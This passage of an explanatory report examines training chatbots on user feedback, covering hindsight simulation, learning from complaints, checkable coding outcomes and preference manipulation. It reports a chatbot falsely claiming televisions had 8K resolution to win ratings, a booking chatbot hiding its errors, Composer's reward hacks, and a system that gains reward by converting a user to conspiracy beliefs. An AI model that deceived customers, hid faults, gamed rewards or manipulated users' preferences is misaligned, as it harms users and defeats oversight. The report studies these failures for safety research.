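A small Llama model trained on immediate judgements reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average outcome was −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average outcome rose to 0.18. In one example, a model trained on immediate judgements claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

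The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in these two ways. The participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which gave a measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
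| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, although one left its customers much worse off. A developer comparing them by thumbs-up feedback would probably have seen no difference.

The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. If the simulator accepted the chatbot's false claim that a television had 8K resolution, the simulated outcome would contain the same error. The simulator doesn't have to be very capable, however. When Liang and colleagues replaced a 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, the average outcome was still positive, at 0.12.

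A chatbot could still game this signal. In the study with real people, participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked customers out of a good purchase might avoid a bad rating later. In the booking simulation by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot similarly steered users away from travelling. Hindsight also requires an outcome that the user will recognise. A buyer can check whether a television has the right screen, but the tenant may never learn whether rent caps make cities more affordable.

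### Corrections and complaints in later messages

A thumbs-down shows only that something displeased the user, but a message such as "Could you label the y-axis?" also explains what was missing. Jin and colleagues classified 26.51% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts at a request that included some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. The larger category is broad, since it includes messages adding a detail the user had forgotten, but messages in this category are far more common than hearts were on Meta's chatbot.

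Complaints also seem safer to learn from than praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Some users had praised the chatbot for ignoring its safety rules, to encourage it to continue. Liu and colleagues also used KTO to train two models towards praised answers and away from those users complained about. On a benchmark of difficult requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3, while the other's rose slightly or substantially, depending on the source of the conversations.

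Jin and colleagues used the content of the complaint instead. They had a Llama model rewrite the disappointing answer in light of the user's next message, then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. An AI judge compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and preferred them 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. But a model trained on answers rewritten without the complaint reached 46.3%, so the content of the complaints accounts for under a third of the gain.

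The method also used a reward model to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original. In a separate comparison, training raised the win rate by 23.4 points with this filtering and by 2.5 without it. Most of the benefit of training on users' criticism therefore depended on filtering by the reward model.

Liu and colleagues were less successful. They had GPT-4o-mini write one answer using the complaint and another from scratch. A reward model preferred the first 48% of the time when it was shown the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. Later work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests that the reward model may have missed real corrections. It may also have been right to reject some answers. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan, a vegan recipe suits that person but isn't a better answer to the original request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues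 used a language model to estimate that only 47.9% of complaints contained something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

The main danger is that the user may be wrong. Suppose the chatbot tells a tenant that rent caps can discourage building, and the tenant replies, "No, that's landlord propaganda. Fix it." Following this instruction removes an accurate statement, and training on the rewrite teaches the chatbot to give in to mistaken objections. A test of whether the rewrite dealt with the complaint would count it as a success. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by simulating users who pointed to steps in mathematical solutions that human experts had already marked as wrong, a check that real users' objections don't come with. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

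Rewriting at least gives the chatbot no direct reward for avoiding complaints. If a developer penalized the chatbot for each complaint, hiding a fault would avoid the penalty just as well as fixing it. The booking chatbot learned to hide its errors for this reason.

### Outcomes that can be checked

Cursor checks whether Composer's edits stay in the user's code. A programmer might accept an edit because the explanation sounded convincing, then remove it when the program crashes. This measure depends less on first impressions than an immediate rating does, and more on whether the code works.

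The improvements in Cursor's A/B test were small, and better code may not explain all of them. The new version of Composer also responded 10.3% faster, so users may have complained less partly because they waited less.

Composer's reward hacks, described earlier, exploited gaps in what Cursor counted without persuading anyone. A developer who switches from rewarding ratings to rewarding outcomes has to watch for such gaps as well as for flattery.

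Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes such hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but people with work to finish notice when the product gets worse, so each hack acts as a bug report. Cursor also runs its own tests on every new version before release. However, users can expose only the faults they notice, and it was the company's monitoring that caught Composer avoiding risky edits. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But users can want things that harm them. Some simulated users, for example, sought encouragement to gamble.

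Code can also last because nobody has found its flaws. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and a reassuring summary could discourage the programmer from looking for it. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, since users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help only if users test the result themselves instead of relying on the model's account of it.

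Outside programming, a developer could check whether a booking exists or whether the notice period in a tenant's letter matches the law, but couldn't check an opinion about rent control in the same way. Checking outcomes is therefore most useful for the practical tasks that least resemble a persuasion experiment.

### Thumbs ratings used only to find faults

A developer can also keep ratings out of the reward and use them to choose which conversations to inspect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of rated answers about tenancy law receive a thumbs-down, but 20% of those about Scotland do. A lawyer reads a sample and finds that the chatbot has been quoting English notice periods. The lawyer decides what the correct answers are, and the developer adds them to the training data and adds Scottish questions to its tests.

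Direct evidence for this use of thumbs ratings is scarce. In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues used written complaints only to select requests. GPT-4o-mini answered the selected requests from scratch, without seeing the complaints, and the researchers trained two smaller models on its answers. They compared this with training on answers to the same number of randomly chosen requests.

On a benchmark of short questions, selecting by complaint gave higher scores than random selection in two of four comparisons, according to the published table (three according to the text). On harder questions, random selection did better in all four, though by less than a point in three of them. Selecting by complaint therefore didn't reliably find more useful training examples. But unlike the lawyer, GPT-4o-mini had no information about what had gone wrong, and a general benchmark might not show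 whether one specific fault had been fixed.

An AI inspector could also share the chatbot's blind spots. In one test with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge pairs of answers in which only one answer had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors that it could fix without being given a complaint, but 72.2% for errors that it had fixed only when given one. User feedback is most valuable for faults that a model can't find by itself, and these seem to be harder for the same model to judge.

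If a developer uses ratings only to select answers for inspection, training no longer directly rewards the chatbot for getting good ratings. The developer's own decisions can bring that incentive back. If managers set a target for fewer thumbs-down, or choose between versions by their ratings as OpenAI did in April 2025, the most agreeable version may still be chosen. Inspecting only disliked answers would also miss a one-sided account of rent control that delighted a tenant. The developer would need to check a sample of approved answers too, with particular attention to false ones.

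### When the user has changed

If immediate ratings are unreliable, it seems natural to look further ahead, and OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight helps if the user's preferences stay the same. Suppose each moment counts 90% as much as the one before it, and the value of any moment lies between 0 and 1. With *N* further steps of hindsight, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

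0.9<sup>*N*+1</sup> / (1 − 0.9)

This limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof doesn't cover conversations that change what the user wants.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a user called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes the idea and values being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who values each showing at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, the total value of showing him conspiracy theories at every step depends on which Bob does the judging:

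| Steps | Bob as he is at each step | Bob at the end | Bob as he was at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | +1,000 | −1,000 |

A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur has no reason to convert him if it looks only one step ahead. If it looks three or more steps ahead, converting him increases the total, so the longer horizon creates the incentive here. Asking Bob for a single judgement at the end is worse, because the believer also approves of the step that changed him, so influencing him increases the reward even over one step. How often he returns wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a believer may be a loyal user.

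A longer horizon does help when the harm eventually lowers the user's own ratings. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but makes people distrust later recommendations. A system that looks further ahead can take this loss of trust into account, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The television buyers are in a similar position because they still want 8K resolution when they discover they don't have it, whereas Bob no longer minds what happened to him.

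Trusting only the original Bob isn't a general solution, because people also change their minds for good reasons, as the tenant might after reading balanced evidence on rent control. A system tied to their earlier views would work against such changes. If Bob had started as a believer, it would act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers could make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine whose judgement should count.

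They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals would let a system influence someone only if every version of that person considered the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Bob's earlier and later selves disagree, so the system could only leave him alone. A developer could learn that Bob had changed by asking his opinion beforehand, as a persuasion experiment does, but would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate.
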